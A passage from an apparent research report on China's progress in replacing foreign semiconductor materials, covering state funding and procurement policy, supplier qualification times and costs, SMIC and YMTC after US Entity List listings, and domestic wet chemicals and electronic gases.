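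A newer national fund may suit materials companies better. American Affairs describes the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, launched in late 2025, as making small, early investments in "hard tech" over 15 to 20 years. It is meant to eventually mobilize up to 1 trillion yuan. A small company needs years to develop a resist or a precursor, so small, long-term investments suit it better than the billions that a fab needs. How much of the fund's money will reach materials companies is unknown.

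### Pressure on fabs to buy Chinese products

The state also presses fabs to buy Chinese products, because suppliers need customers as well as capital. The firmest purchasing rule applies only to equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities require fabs seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. Officials reportedly relax the rule for advanced production lines where no suitable Chinese equipment exists. An American Affairs article forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to source half of its equipment domestically. Neither figure covers the chemicals or wafers that fabs buy.

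Beijing's reported push toward qualified local materials suppliers is less formal and has no known quota. Huawei is the telecoms company at the centre of the state's chip effort, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 in a supply network of about two thousand companies, according to American Affairs.

The state also owns part of both the buyer and the supplier in many sales. At the end of November 2025, Phases I and II of the Big Fund together held about 6.4% of SMIC, counting a Hong Kong affiliate, and they also had stakes in suppliers such as NSIG. The SMIC stake is too small for the fund to dictate what SMIC buys, but it gives the fund a reason to introduce the two companies and ask why a trial has stalled.

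Since 2017 the government has also subsidized insurance for the first batches of listed new materials. The supplier buys the policy, and the customer can claim if the material is defective. This addresses a fab's main objection to a new supplier, the risk of defective material, though the payout for a bad drum of photoresist may be much less than the value of the wafers it ruins.

### Dichlorosilane

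China protects domestic makers of dichlorosilane, a film-deposition gas, by requiring cash deposits on imports from Japan. According to Chan and Yamaguchi, the Commerce Ministry found that Japanese exporters had dumped the gas, meaning sold it in China at unfairly low prices, and had harmed Chinese producers. From September 8, 2026, importers had to leave a deposit with customs on each shipment. Stan (2026), in *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*, gives the rates as 80.8% for Denal Silane, a joint venture of Denka and Air Liquide, and 99.2% for Shin-Etsu and every other Japanese exporter. A fab that imports 1 million yuan of the gas from Shin-Etsu must therefore deposit almost another 1 million yuan.

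The measure is provisional, pending a final ruling. The ministry opened the case on January 7 and gave interested parties ten days to comment on the preliminary finding. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and said Tokyo would "respond appropriately" to prevent unfair harm to Japanese companies.

Stan argues that the deposits achieve the same result as an export control while attracting less attention, but an export control would deprive Japan of something, whereas the deposits make a gas more expensive for China's own fabs. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, so Beijing would be taking a risk if local producers couldn't replace most of the supply. The ministry therefore probably believes that they can, at least for less demanding uses. The dispute over Taiwan also helps explain the deposits, because the case opened two months after the dispute began.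 This motive is hard to separate from protection of local producers, and a final ruling that kept the deposits after relations had improved would be better evidence of protection.

### Too little support, or too much of the same kind?

In March 2026 Li Shaoping, a deputy to the National People's Congress, called for stronger national support for chip materials, including more basic research and better-run pilot plants, where companies learn to make a laboratory product in quantity. Li is chairman of Sinophorus, which describes itself as China's largest producer of electronic chemicals. Cheng (2026) reports in *Beef up policy support for chip materials* that he also asked planners to prevent "excessive duplication and low-price competition".

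Li has an interest in both requests, since his company already has 460,000 tonnes of annual capacity and would benefit from fewer new entrants. But the wafer business supports his complaint about duplication. In its reply to the exchange, NSIG compared itself with four other Chinese wafer makers and blamed falling prices partly on stronger competition. By the end of 2025 it had written down its inventory by 14.82%. Several companies, many with state investors, seem to have expanded at once and then cut prices to fill their plants. Weak demand doesn't fully explain the falling prices, since SEMI was forecasting that the area of wafers shipped worldwide would grow by about 5.4% in 2025.

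Some of this duplication may be worth the cost to Beijing. A fab with two Chinese wafer suppliers is safer than a fab with one, and price wars make local products more attractive to fabs that would otherwise keep buying Japanese ones. The waste comes from paying several companies to make the same easier products while nobody makes the harder ones. Li's own example suggests that the harder ones don't always need much capital to start. He said China relied on imports for more than 95% of its supply of photo-initiators, a photoresist ingredient. Sinophorus paid just over 46 million yuan for the technology to make them, while the Big Fund's stake in the Hefei memory fab cost about 315 times as much. Building a plant and getting customers to qualify the product will cost far more than the technology did, but a shortage of money is probably not the main reason China still imports such ingredients.

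## How long does it take to replace a foreign supplier, and what happened at SMIC and YMTC?

A Chinese supplier with a finished product often needs another two or three years to get it onto a fab's production line, because the fab has to test it first. SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC were already buying from Chinese materials suppliers when the United States put the two chipmakers on the Entity List. The listings probably sped up their shift to Chinese suppliers.

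### Qualification step by step

Customers qualify a new supplier in stages, moving from cheap tests to expensive ones. Anji Microelectronics, a Shanghai maker of polishing slurry, says in its 2019 draft prospectus that customers first review the supplier and its price, then test samples, try a small batch and check its stability before they order in volume.

The fab's laboratory first measures the sample's impurities and particles and compares them with those of the material already in use. These tests can rule a product out but can't prove that it will work. According to SEMI, subtle variations in properties that the specification doesn't cover can still affect wafers, and neither the fab nor the supplier has all the information needed to fix the problem alone.

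Engineers next try the material on test wafers, which carry no saleable chips. For a slurry, they measure how fast it removes a film and whether it scratches the wafer. HORIBA, a maker of measuring instruments, explains on its slurry page, *化学机械抛光(CMP)浆料*, that particles of the wrong size change the removal rate and that a few oversized clumps are enough to cause scratches.

The fab then tries the material on production wafers, which it could lose. Engineers usually split a batch of wafers, process one part with the new material and the rest with the old one, and keep every other step the same. A chip takes about three months to make, so they wait that long for a full result. They repeat the trial with other batches of the material. They also run finished chips at high temperature and voltage to see whether they fail early. A standard version of this test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

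At some point the fab's staff visit the supplier's plant to check its raw materials, filters, packaging and record-keeping. Brewer Science's *Advanced Quality Control and Supply Chain Management for Lithography Materials* describes how the company, as a supplier, tests its material on wafers, sends customers a qualification batch, writes a plan for controlling production and checks that its own measurements are repeatable. Vazhaeparambil points out in a conference abstract for SEMI that contamination can come from the fab's tools or from handling between the supplier and the tool, as well as from the material itself. A fab therefore has to test the drums and pipes along with the chemical.

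Volume orders usually start small, and the fab repeats some of the tests whenever the supplier moves a production line or changes an ingredient. A Chinese company that wins approval for a resist made with Japanese resin will therefore have to go through part of the process again when it switches to Chinese resin.

Three production trials in a row take nine months and the ageing test adds six weeks, so even a product that passes everything the first time needs most of a year. A fab can run the trials in parallel, but that puts more wafers at risk before it sees any results.

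Approval at one fab does not carry over to the next. Anji says that customers at the same node need different slurries because their processes differ. An undeclared fab that exactly copied a declared fab's process could reuse most of the qualification work and order the same products. Developing its own process would require months of trials and close contact with suppliers, so more people would have a chance to notice the fab.

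### Documented times

Few suppliers publish qualification times. Huate Gas, a Chinese specialty gas supplier, reported in its 2019 prospectus that qualification took two to three years for chip customers and one to two years for display panel makers. For other materials, company histories give the time from the start of a project to volume sales, which includes development as well as qualification.

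| Supplier and material | Start | Volume production or sales | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anji, slurries for 45–28nm | state-funded project, 2011 | by the end of 2018 | at most 7 years |
| Dinglong, polishing pads | research, 2012 | 2016 | 4 years |
| Hengkun, lithography materials and precursors | move into chip materials, 2014 | own products from 2020 | 6 years |
| Dinglong, KrF and ArF photoresists | research, 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |

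The Hengkun dates come from Laoyaoba, a Chinese chip-industry news site. The company took some time to begin selling its own products in earnest, and those sales passed 100 million yuan in 2022.

These times are longer than qualification alone takes, because they can include years a company spent developing a formula before sending it to a fab. The table also leaves out companies that gave up, so it understates the difficulty. The figures for whole product lines don't show how few individual products succeed. By 2026 Dinglong had developed more than 40 high-end photoresists, of which nearly 30 had reached customer qualification and eight had batch orders.

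Dinglong's resists took less time than its pads, even though resist is generally the harder product. The company had fabs as customers by then, and those fabs had more reason to want a Chinese resist in 2022 than a Chinese pad in 2012. The dates alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

### Why a discount is not enough

A fab that changes suppliers to save money is taking a large risk for a small gain. Consider a hypothetical fab that is thinking of switching to a cheaper Chinese slurry, with the following assumptions:

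| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Output | 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year |
| Value of a finished wafer | $3,000 |
| Spending on this slurry | $5 a wafer |
| Discount from the new supplier | 20% |
| Cost of qualification | $1 million, spread over five years |
| Wafers ruined by one bad batch | 5,000, or three days' output |

The discount saves 600,000 × $5 × 20% = $600,000 a year. Qualification costs $200,000 a year, which leaves the fab a gain of $400,000. One bad batch costs it 5,000 × $3,000 = $15 million, or more than 37 years of gains. The switch loses money if it raises the chance of a bad batch by more than about 2.7 percentage points a year, and a fab can hardly be sure of staying below that with a supplier it has never used.

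Yield matters even more. The fab's annual output is worth $1.8 billion, so if the new slurry lowers the share of working chips by one percentage point, the fab loses about $18 million a year, or 30 times the discount.

The assumed loss from a bad batch is modest compared with the best-known real case. In 2019, a photoresist problem at Fab 14B, a plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, reduced the company's revenue for one quarter by $550 million, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. TSMC expected to make up the lost wafers in the next quarter, so the lasting cost was smaller. It traced the fault to a component that had left a foreign polymer in the resist. The fab was already using the material, so the incident shows that qualification reduces the risk of a bad batch but doesn't eliminate it.

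### What a supply threat changes

A fab that might lose its foreign supplier has to compare the risk of a bad batch with the risk of having no material. Suppose the Chinese slurry in the example adds a 10% chance each year of a $15 million loss. This costs $1.5 million a year on average, or $1.1 million after the $400,000 gain. Suppose also that a cut-off would stop the fab for three months while it rushed a substitute through testing. At $150 million of output a month, the fab would lose $450 million. Qualifying the Chinese slurry is then worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is more than 1.1 / 450, or about 0.24% a year.

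The result depends heavily on the fab having no other option. If the fab has already qualified a Japanese slurry, losing the American one may do it very little harm. A restriction by the United States alone may therefore help no Chinese company. Chinese suppliers gain more when fabs expect several governments to act together, or when no other foreign product is available.

The fab can get most of the protection without switching completely. If it uses the Chinese slurry on a tenth of its wafers, three days with a bad batch ruin 500 wafers instead of 5,000, and the loss falls to $1.5 million. The local supplier gets regular orders and production data, and the fab can quickly buy more from it in an emergency. Using two suppliers means more testing and smaller discounts, but this costs little compared with three months without production.

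Fabs can limit the risk further by starting with less demanding work. At the end of 2018, Anji was selling slurries in volume for 130nm to 28nm, while customers were still qualifying its 14nm products. When Hengkun applied to list its shares in December 2024, it was supplying i-line and KrF resists in volume, but customers were still testing its ArF resist. A fab can also use a new resist on a chip's coarser layers, where a slightly ragged line is less likely to break a circuit.

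A supply threat also gives fabs a reason to share defect data, which they normally guard closely. Liao describes slurry makers and fabs adjusting formulas, running the process and examining defects together. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) gives more concrete evidence for tools. It reports that Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic toolmaker can learn from the foreign machine's results. A fab could compare domestic and foreign slurry in the same way at much lower cost.

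Accepting a lower yield is the most expensive concession, and there is little direct evidence that fabs have done so to replace a foreign materials supplier. Patel and colleagues say that yields on SMIC's advanced chips are rumoured to be poor and that the fabs would not be viable without subsidies. But a fab without EUV has other reasons for poor yields, so the rumours are weak evidence about the effect of its chemicals.

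### SMIC after December 2020

The US Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List on December 18, 2020, citing its links to China's military industry. Officials would normally refuse licences for items uniquely required to make chips at 10nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case.

Few materials fell clearly into the first group, since fabs use most acids, gases and slurries at many nodes. Licences were also easy to get at first. The department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to figures a congressional committee released in October 2021. That is the value companies were allowed to ship, and actual sales were probably much lower. Even so, the listing looks more like a warning than a cut-off for most materials. It did not stop Japanese suppliers from selling products that fell outside US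 rules to SMIC.

The best-documented replacement of a foreign material at SMIC happened before the listing. SMIC's subsidiaries accounted for 66% of Anji's revenue in 2016 and 2017 and 60% in 2018. The 2018 sales were worth about 148 million yuan, mostly for slurry but also for chemicals that strip photoresist. Anji named American and Japanese companies as its main competitors, so many of these sales presumably displaced theirs. Anji began working on slurries for 90–65nm chips in a state project in 2009, more than a decade before SMIC's listing.

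There is no comparable public account of which foreign materials SMIC has replaced since the listing, or with which Chinese products. SMIC is a plausible early customer for most Chinese suppliers, but a supplier's statement that it sells to "a leading domestic fab" does not show that it replaced a foreign supplier. The fab may have given it some of its additional orders while buying as much from abroad as before.

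More is known about tools than about chemicals. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them automatically. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips, while the other could import many tools because it officially runs older processes. Patel and colleagues suspect that the two fabs share equipment. If so, sharing chemicals would be easier, since workers can move a drum across a site more discreetly than an etching machine. American materials may therefore have kept reaching SMIC's advanced production after the rules were supposed to stop them.

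SMIC's revenue grew quickly after the listing, from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $7.3 billion in 2022, helped by higher prices during a worldwide chip shortage, and reached $8.0 billion in 2024. The company also moved to more advanced chips. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers for the main part of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip by October 2024, using its 7nm-class and 6nm-class processes. They put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. This growth shows that SMIC did not run short of materials for long, but not whether they came from China, from Japan or from the United States under licence.

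### YMTC after December 2022

The restrictions on YMTC came in two steps. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the end-use rule for advanced fabs, which covered flash memory with 128 or more layers, a product YMTC already made. In December, the bureau's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) added 36 names. YMTC was among them, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

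Alper (2022) reports in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* that officials feared YMTC could pass American technology to Huawei and to Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras. The listing required YMTC's suppliers to get licences, which were hard to obtain. The October rules had already imposed much the same requirement on American slurries and gases for YMTC's advanced production, so the listing mainly extended it to the remaining sales, such as those for older products or by sellers who didn't know what the fab made.

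The loss of tools was immediate. Patel and colleagues quote the finance chief of the American toolmaker Lam Research as saying that "perhaps our largest customer", a Chinese maker of flash memory, had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23". He did not name the customer, but YMTC is the obvious candidate. He dated the restriction to "when the regulations came out", which fits October better than December.

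YMTC's response is less certain. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that YMTC had a secret project called Wudangshan to make its newer chips with only Chinese equipment. One source said YMTC had placed large orders with Naura, a Beijing toolmaker. A production line with only Chinese tools could still use Japanese photoresist, so the project is not evidence that Chinese suppliers can provide the materials.

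Like SMIC, YMTC was buying Chinese materials before it was listed. It was one of Anji's five largest customers between 2016 and 2018, when it was a very young company. Xiamen-based Hengkun took another route into Chinese memory and logic fabs. According to Laoyaoba, it first sold imported lithography materials and precursors, which passed tests at several large Chinese fabs in 2017. It then developed its own versions, which customers began to approve from 2020. Selling imports gave Hengkun access to customers and a chance to learn what their processes needed. It also means that the same company could supply both foreign materials and their Chinese replacements.

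YMTC has since done more for suppliers than place orders. Hengkun listed its shares in Shanghai in November 2025 with backing from a fund linked to YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China Photoresist Maker Hengkun Goes Public on STAR Market with YMTC-Tied Fund* (2025). In March 2026, DIGITIMES's *China moves into high-end photoresist production* reported that YMTC was also supporting Dinglong as it increased production of high-end resist. Time on a production line probably helps such companies more than money, because they can raise capital elsewhere but need a memory fab to learn how a resist behaves in one. Neither case shows that YMTC has stopped buying a particular foreign resist.

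At the time of the listing, the research firm TrendForce warned that YMTC might leave the market for 3D flash memory by 2024, according to *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024*, AleksandarK's repost of the forecast on the hardware site TechPowerUp. YMTC did not leave, and in early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new YMTC chip and counted nearly 300 layers, more than twice the number at which the October 2022 controls begin. YMTC might still have grown faster with access to American tools, so its survival does not show that the restrictions had no effect.

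### Did the listings speed up substitution?

Chinese materials suppliers had a foothold before SMIC or YMTC was listed. Anji was already selling to both companies, the state had been funding slurry development since 2009, and Hengkun's own products were winning approval in the year SMIC was listed. Hengkun's sales of those products passed 100 million yuan in 2022, too early for YMTC's listing to have affected the year's revenue.

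The timing of later sales is consistent with some acceleration. If fabs began testing more Chinese products after the restrictions of late 2022, a delay of two to three years would bring volume orders in 2025 and 2026. Dinglong's resists reached volume sales in 2025. In March 2026, Levi Li described Chinese resist suppliers more broadly as moving from pilot tests to mass supply in *China's photoresist push moves from lab wins to mass supply*. But Dinglong started its resist research in 2022, and projects that began before the restrictions would have matured at around the same time. Chinese fabs were also expanding, which gave suppliers more customers regardless of US policy.

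The effect was probably larger for tools than for materials. YMTC lost access to American machines that it could not easily buy elsewhere, while a fab that lost an American chemical could often buy from Japan. Among materials, the listings should have helped Chinese companies most where the main foreign supplier was American, as in slurries and pads, and least where Japanese companies dominate, as in photoresist. The recent progress in photoresist therefore owes more to fear of Japanese restrictions than to what the Entity List blocked.

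A comparison with the memory maker CXMT would be a better test, because the United States did not list CXMT in 2020 or 2022. If YMTC's purchases of Chinese materials had risen much faster than CXMT's after 2022, the listing would be a likely cause. Neither company publishes its purchases in enough detail to check. Liao names CXMT, SMIC and YMTC as places where Chinese suppliers test their products, which suggests that a fab did not have to be listed to start preparing for a listing.

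## How far has China come in wet chemicals and electronic gases?

Chinese companies now make the main bulk acids and hydrogen peroxide at the purity that advanced fabs require, and they sell two important gases to leading chipmakers abroad. They are weaker in several etching gases and in cleaners and etchants that depend on a recipe. Liao attributes the progress in wet chemicals partly to China's basic chemical industry, which already had the capacity, engineers and low costs but lacked the required purity.

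### Making G5 hydrogen peroxide

Industrial hydrogen peroxide, which paper mills use as bleach, contains organic residues, metals from pipes and tanks, and often stabilizers.

A purifier may start by distilling the peroxide, at low pressure because it decomposes when hot. Water and peroxide evaporate, and most of the metal stays behind. Some plants push the liquid through a reverse-osmosis membrane instead. The peroxide then flows through columns of ion-exchange resin, small plastic beads carrying loosely attached ions. One kind of bead takes up metal ions and releases hydrogen ions, while another takes up negatively charged impurities such as sulfate. Finally, the plant pumps the peroxide through very fine membrane filters to catch particles, and fills drums or tankers under clean-room conditions.

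Suppose the peroxide starts with one part per million of iron, or 1,000,000 ppt, and each resin column removes 99% of the iron that reaches it. Three columns would leave

1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1 ppt

If the beads in the last column release 5 ppt of iron, adding more columns of the same resin won't bring the peroxide below 5 ppt. The plant has to purify the resin too. According to Sinophorus's 2025 annual report, the company developed automated equipment to pretreat its resin and reduced the metals in its peroxide to 1.5 ppt.

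Sulfuric acid needs a different method because it boils at over 300°C. Producers usually purify sulfur trioxide gas and absorb it in very clean water or acid. Sinophorus built its own sulfur trioxide plant because the liquid form is dangerous and expensive to transport. The company reports that its acid now matches that of Germany's BASF on measures such as particle count.

The container can undo all of this. Sinophorus's target for a G5 drum is less than 10 ppt of metal impurities. A 200-litre drum holds about 220 kg of peroxide, so the whole allowance is

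220 kg × 10 × 10⁻¹² = 2.2 micrograms

A speck of iron about as wide as a human hair weighs that much. Sinophorus has spent about 5 million yuan developing its own drums and has chosen Chinese raw materials for them, so it presumably relied on foreign ones before.

Measurement is another limit, because the mass spectrometers that laboratories usually use to test for metals can't detect amounts smaller than the traces already in the instrument and the test bottles. In its 2025 annual report (2026), the Suzhou company Crystal Clear puts the metals in its peroxide below 1 part per trillion (ppt), which it describes as the detection limit of the most advanced instruments. Elsewhere, it says it has entered the era of parts per quadrillion, a unit a thousand times smaller, but it can't demonstrate that with instruments that stop at 1 ppt.

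### Who makes which chemicals

Crystal Clear and Sinophorus publish the most detail about their products. Each describes itself as China's largest producer in some respect, which is probably true of both. Crystal Clear can make 436,000 tonnes of high-purity chemicals a year and used about 65% of that capacity in 2025. Sinophorus had 404,200 tonnes of capacity at the end of 2025, including raw materials, less than the 460,000 tonnes that Cheng reported in March 2026.

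| Producer | Chemical | Reported grade | Sales in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Clear | hydrogen peroxide | G5 | over 100,000 tonnes |
| Crystal Clear | sulfuric acid | G5 | up more than 40% |
| Crystal Clear | isopropyl alcohol, for drying wafers | G5 | several thousand tonnes |
| Sinophorus | sulfuric acid, hydrogen peroxide | G5 | part of 159,200 tonnes of bulk chemicals for chips |
| Sinophorus | phosphoric acid | G3 | part of the same 159,200 tonnes |
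| Sinophorus | ammonia solution | G5, in customer tests | small quantities |

The G3 grade listed for phosphoric acid in this table is the highest in the industry standard for that acid. Sinophorus limits the metal content of its phosphoric acid to 5 parts per billion, 500 times the 10 parts per trillion it allows for a G5 drum. A fab that strips films with hot phosphoric acid can tolerate this level. A localization rate for "G5 chemicals" therefore leaves out an acid that Chinese companies make well.

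Other Chinese producers include Jianghua Micro, which sells acids and formulated products to chip and display makers, and Do-Fluoride, which makes hydrofluoric acid.

The companies' statements about nodes are weaker evidence than their product grades, because a product can meet the specification for a node without any fab using it there. Sinophorus says its products are suitable for 28nm and below, and Jiangsu province has certified a Crystal Clear peroxide "for 5nm processes". Foreign sales are more convincing, because a fab in Taiwan or South Korea has no political reason to buy from China. Sinophorus says that chipmakers including TSMC and SK Hynix have approved its products, and it exported $25.9 million worth in 2025, about an eighth of its revenue. Crystal Clear exports some products to Japan and Southeast Asia.

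Shipping costs also favour local suppliers of bulk chemicals. Crystal Clear earned nearly 430 million yuan from its peroxide, or about 4.3 yuan ($0.60) a kilogram. At that price, shipping a heavy, hazardous liquid from Japan adds a lot to the cost. America and Europe are no more self-sufficient in wet chemicals than China. The research firm TECHCET, in Semiconductor Digest, describes their supply chains as heavily dependent on imports from Asia.

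### Does China make less than 30% of its G5 chemicals?

In July 2026 the Chinese financial website CFi put the localization rate of the G5 market at under 30%, in *AI去日化加速 湿电子化学品国产替代正当时* ("As AI speeds the move away from Japan, the time is right for domestic wet chemicals"). It doesn't give a source for the figure or specify whether it measures value or volume. The article also summarizes an unnamed broker's report that recommends shares in Sinophorus, Crystal Clear, Jianghua Micro and Do-Fluoride. A low figure helps such a recommendation because it suggests the companies have more room to grow.

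The figure is wrong for peroxide if Crystal Clear's own estimate is right. The company claims over 40% of the Chinese market for high-purity peroxide, and Sinophorus and others supply more. But Crystal Clear has the opposite interest, in looking dominant, and its report also describes Chinese suppliers' share of sales to fabs with 200 mm or larger wafers as still low.

Even so, the peroxide data alone don't disprove the 30% figure. Sales of 100,000 tonnes and a 40% share imply a market of about 250,000 tonnes. The China Electronics Materials Association forecast that Chinese chip production would use 1.54 million tonnes of wet chemicals of all grades in 2025, so peroxide would be about 16% of the total. If peroxide made up the same share of G5 demand, the overall G5 rate would be under 30% as long as Chinese suppliers met less than about 28% of demand for the other chemicals.

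Total output suggests they meet more than that, at least by weight and across all grades. At 65% of capacity, Crystal Clear would have made about 282,000 tonnes of high-purity chemicals in 2025. Adding Sinophorus's sales to chip customers, including 10,000 tonnes of formulated products, brings the total to about 451,000 tonnes, or 29% of the association's forecast. The two companies' real share is smaller because some of Crystal Clear's output goes to display and solar companies and both companies export, but the calculation leaves out every other Chinese supplier.

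The 30% figure is therefore probably too low for bulk chemicals by weight. It may be about right by value, or for the most advanced fabs alone, but nothing published so far is enough to tell.

### Formulated cleaners and etchants

A formulated product is a mixture that does a particular job, such as dissolving one film without damaging the one next to it. Engineers measure this as selectivity, the ratio of the two etching rates. In 3D flash memory, for example, the fab builds a stack of alternating silicon nitride and silicon oxide layers, then dissolves the nitride from the side with hot phosphoric acid. If the acid has to etch 500 nm sideways through the nitride, at a selectivity of 50 it also removes about 10 nm of the oxide, which can ruin layers only a few tens of nanometres thick. At a selectivity of 500, it removes 1 nm. Suppliers use additives to raise the selectivity and keep the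 recipes secret.

China's advantage in basic chemicals helps less here, because even a very pure acid has the wrong selectivity without the right additive. Each formulation also has to suit the films a customer uses. Foreign companies such as Entegris, DuPont, Merck and BASF have spent decades developing their formulations with leading chipmakers.

Sinophorus's sales to chip customers in 2025 give an idea of the difference between the two businesses:

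| | Bulk chemicals | Formulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 159,200 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Growth in volume | 48% | 15% |
| Revenue | 1,005 million yuan | 228 million yuan |
| Average price per tonne | about 6,300 yuan | about 22,800 yuan |

Formulated products sell for more than three times as much but are growing much more slowly. Sinophorus has 111 of them in development. Of these, 45 have done well in tests at customers with advanced processes, and 18 have moved from testing to sales. It has its first orders for mixtures it developed to selectively etch silicon or silicon-germanium in 5nm processes and advanced packaging. But it acknowledges that Chinese wet chemicals still clearly lag behind foreign ones at advanced nodes.

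Sinophorus also counts Entegris among its customers. A Chinese fab that buys an American cleaner may therefore be getting some Chinese acid back.

### Two kinds of gas business

Unlike specialty gases, bulk gases such as nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen are usually piped in from a plant that a gas company builds next to the fab, under a contract of about 15 years. Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products therefore still supply many older Chinese fabs, but Chinese companies are winning much of the new business. Guangzhou-based Guanggang Gases alone won 41% of the capacity that chip and display makers in China contracted in 2024, according to the Shenqitou Industry Research Institute (2025), a Shenzhen consultancy, in *中国电子气体产业发展报告* ("Report on the development of China's electronic gas industry"). Most helium, however, still comes from abroad.

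Specialty gases come in cylinders, in small quantities and many varieties. Shenqitou puts their localization rate in chipmaking at under 25% and estimates that Chinese companies can make only 20–30% of the varieties that chipmakers need. The second figure matters more to a fab that loses its foreign suppliers. Shenqitou says a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month, each 200 mm across, uses 56 specialty gases and spends about 50 million yuan a year on them. That works out to about 83 yuan a wafer. Even if Chinese companies could supply 50 of these gases, the fab would have to stop production without the other six.

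Containers and measurement limit Chinese producers of gases, as they do producers of acids. Moisture or metal from a cylinder's inner wall can contaminate purified gas. Shenqitou reports that Chinese producers still import cylinders and pipes for ultrapure gases and are well behind foreign companies in detecting the smallest traces of impurities.

### Etching and chamber-cleaning gases

China's strongest position is in nitrogen trifluoride. Deposition machines coat their own walls as well as the wafers, and a plasma of this gas removes the coating by turning it into a vapour that the machine can pump out. PERIC, a state-owned producer in Handan, reports an annual capacity of 18,500 tonnes in its 2025 annual report (2026). Shenqitou lists two other Chinese producers, Nata Opto-electronic and Haohua, with capacities of 8,300 and 5,000 tonnes, and both were building more.

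PERIC's customers include TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix. PERIC reports that fabs outside China use its nitrogen trifluoride in 3nm production and are testing it for 2nm. Shenqitou says foreign companies supply almost all the key gases used at 7nm and below. Given PERIC's report, the reason can't be that every Chinese gas is too impure. Shenqitou also puts PERIC's "global coverage" in nitrogen trifluoride at 65%, which probably means the share of potential customers that buy from PERIC, not PERIC's share of world sales.

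Chinese companies are less established in the gases used for the finest etching. Hexafluorobutadiene is used to etch deep, narrow holes, such as those in 3D flash memory. PERIC makes it at 99.99% purity but had only reached small-batch supply by the end of 2025. Haohua has 1,200 tonnes of capacity, which Shenqitou ranks first in the world, but capacity doesn't show that advanced fabs have approved the product. PERIC still describes localization of the gas as low.

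Japan leads in several other etching gases. Adeka and Resonac dominate high-purity chlorine, Adeka is also a main producer of hydrogen bromide, and Kanto Denka supplies about 60% of the world's carbonyl sulfide. Chinese companies sell some chlorine and hydrogen bromide but have not displaced the Japanese producers.

### Film-forming and doping gases

Tungsten hexafluoride gas deposits a film of tungsten in the tiny vertical holes that connect a chip's layers. PERIC can make 2,000 tonnes a year, which it calls the largest capacity in the world, and exports to many of the same chipmakers. In *六氟化钨持续紧俏，三氟甲磺酸需求向好* ("Tungsten hexafluoride remains tight, triflic acid demand improves"), China Post Securities analysts Wu and Zhai (2026) wrote in April that the gas was still in short supply. Foreign buyers may therefore depend on PERIC more than it depends on any one of them.

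Capacity figures for silane and ammonia can overstate China's progress in chipmaking gases because solar-cell factories use far more of both than chip fabs do. Henan Silane Technology can make 6,100 tonnes of silane a year but used only 44% of that capacity in 2024. Its silane revenue was 76 million yuan in the first half of 2025, compared with 327 million in all of 2024, as growth in solar-cell production slowed and competitors expanded. China has plenty of silane, but advanced fabs may not have approved much of it. Japan still leads in ultrapure dichlorosilane, despite the deposits Beijing now requires on imports.

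Chinese companies already sell the doping gases arsine, phosphine and boron trifluoride in volume, including arsine and phosphine in safer low-pressure cylinders. Nata is the leading Chinese producer of arsine and phosphine, and Entegris is one of the foreign alternatives. Sinophorus is building a plant for 35 tonnes of phosphine a year and is trying to raise its purity from six nines in the pilot plant to seven in production. US law controls the purest arsine and phosphine, so local supply matters more for these two than for most gases.

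### Laser gases

The lasers in KrF and ArF lithography machines run on mixtures that are mostly neon, with small amounts of fluorine and either krypton or argon. A slightly wrong mixture can weaken the beam or damage the laser, so fabs prefer gas that the laser's maker has approved. The two main makers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton.

In 2025, ASML's subsidiary Cymer approved PERIC's mixture of argon, xenon and neon, and Gigaphoton approved both that mixture and one of krypton and neon. PERIC also makes the fluorine mixtures that lithography lasers need, but doesn't list them among those approvals. Huate Gas's 2025 ESG report (2026) describes the Foshan-based company as the only Chinese one with several laser gases approved by both ASML and Gigaphoton. This is still true because PERIC has only one mixture approved by both. According to Shenqitou, new Chinese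 capacity has also created a surplus of rare gases and pushed down prices. Chinese fabs should therefore be able to get most of their laser gas from domestic suppliers, though they still depend on foreign companies for the lasers.

### What advanced fabs still buy abroad

Chinese fabs don't publish their chemical purchases. The likeliest imports are products for which Chinese supply is small or recent and a few foreign companies have long dominated:

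| Product | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Formulated cleaners and etchants | Entegris, DuPont, Merck, BASF | growing, weak at advanced nodes |
| Hydrogen peroxide | Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, Solvay, BASF | strong, some imports likely |
| Hexafluorobutadiene | Merck, Kanto Denka, Central Glass, Daikin | large capacity, limited approval |
| Chlorine and hydrogen bromide | Adeka, Resonac | some volume sales |
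| Carbonyl sulfide | Kanto Denka | little evidence of supply |
| Dichlorosilane | Shin-Etsu, Denal Silane, Sumitomo Seika | weak in the ultrapure grade |

Chinese fabs can buy from some foreign companies without importing, because those companies have plants in China. Daikin can make 200 tonnes of hexafluorobutadiene a year in Suzhou, where Merck also has a specialty-gas plant, and Kanto Denka has a factory in Xuancheng. Customs records won't show deliveries from these plants to Chinese fabs, although the parent companies can still know about them.

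## How far has China come in polishing slurries and pads?

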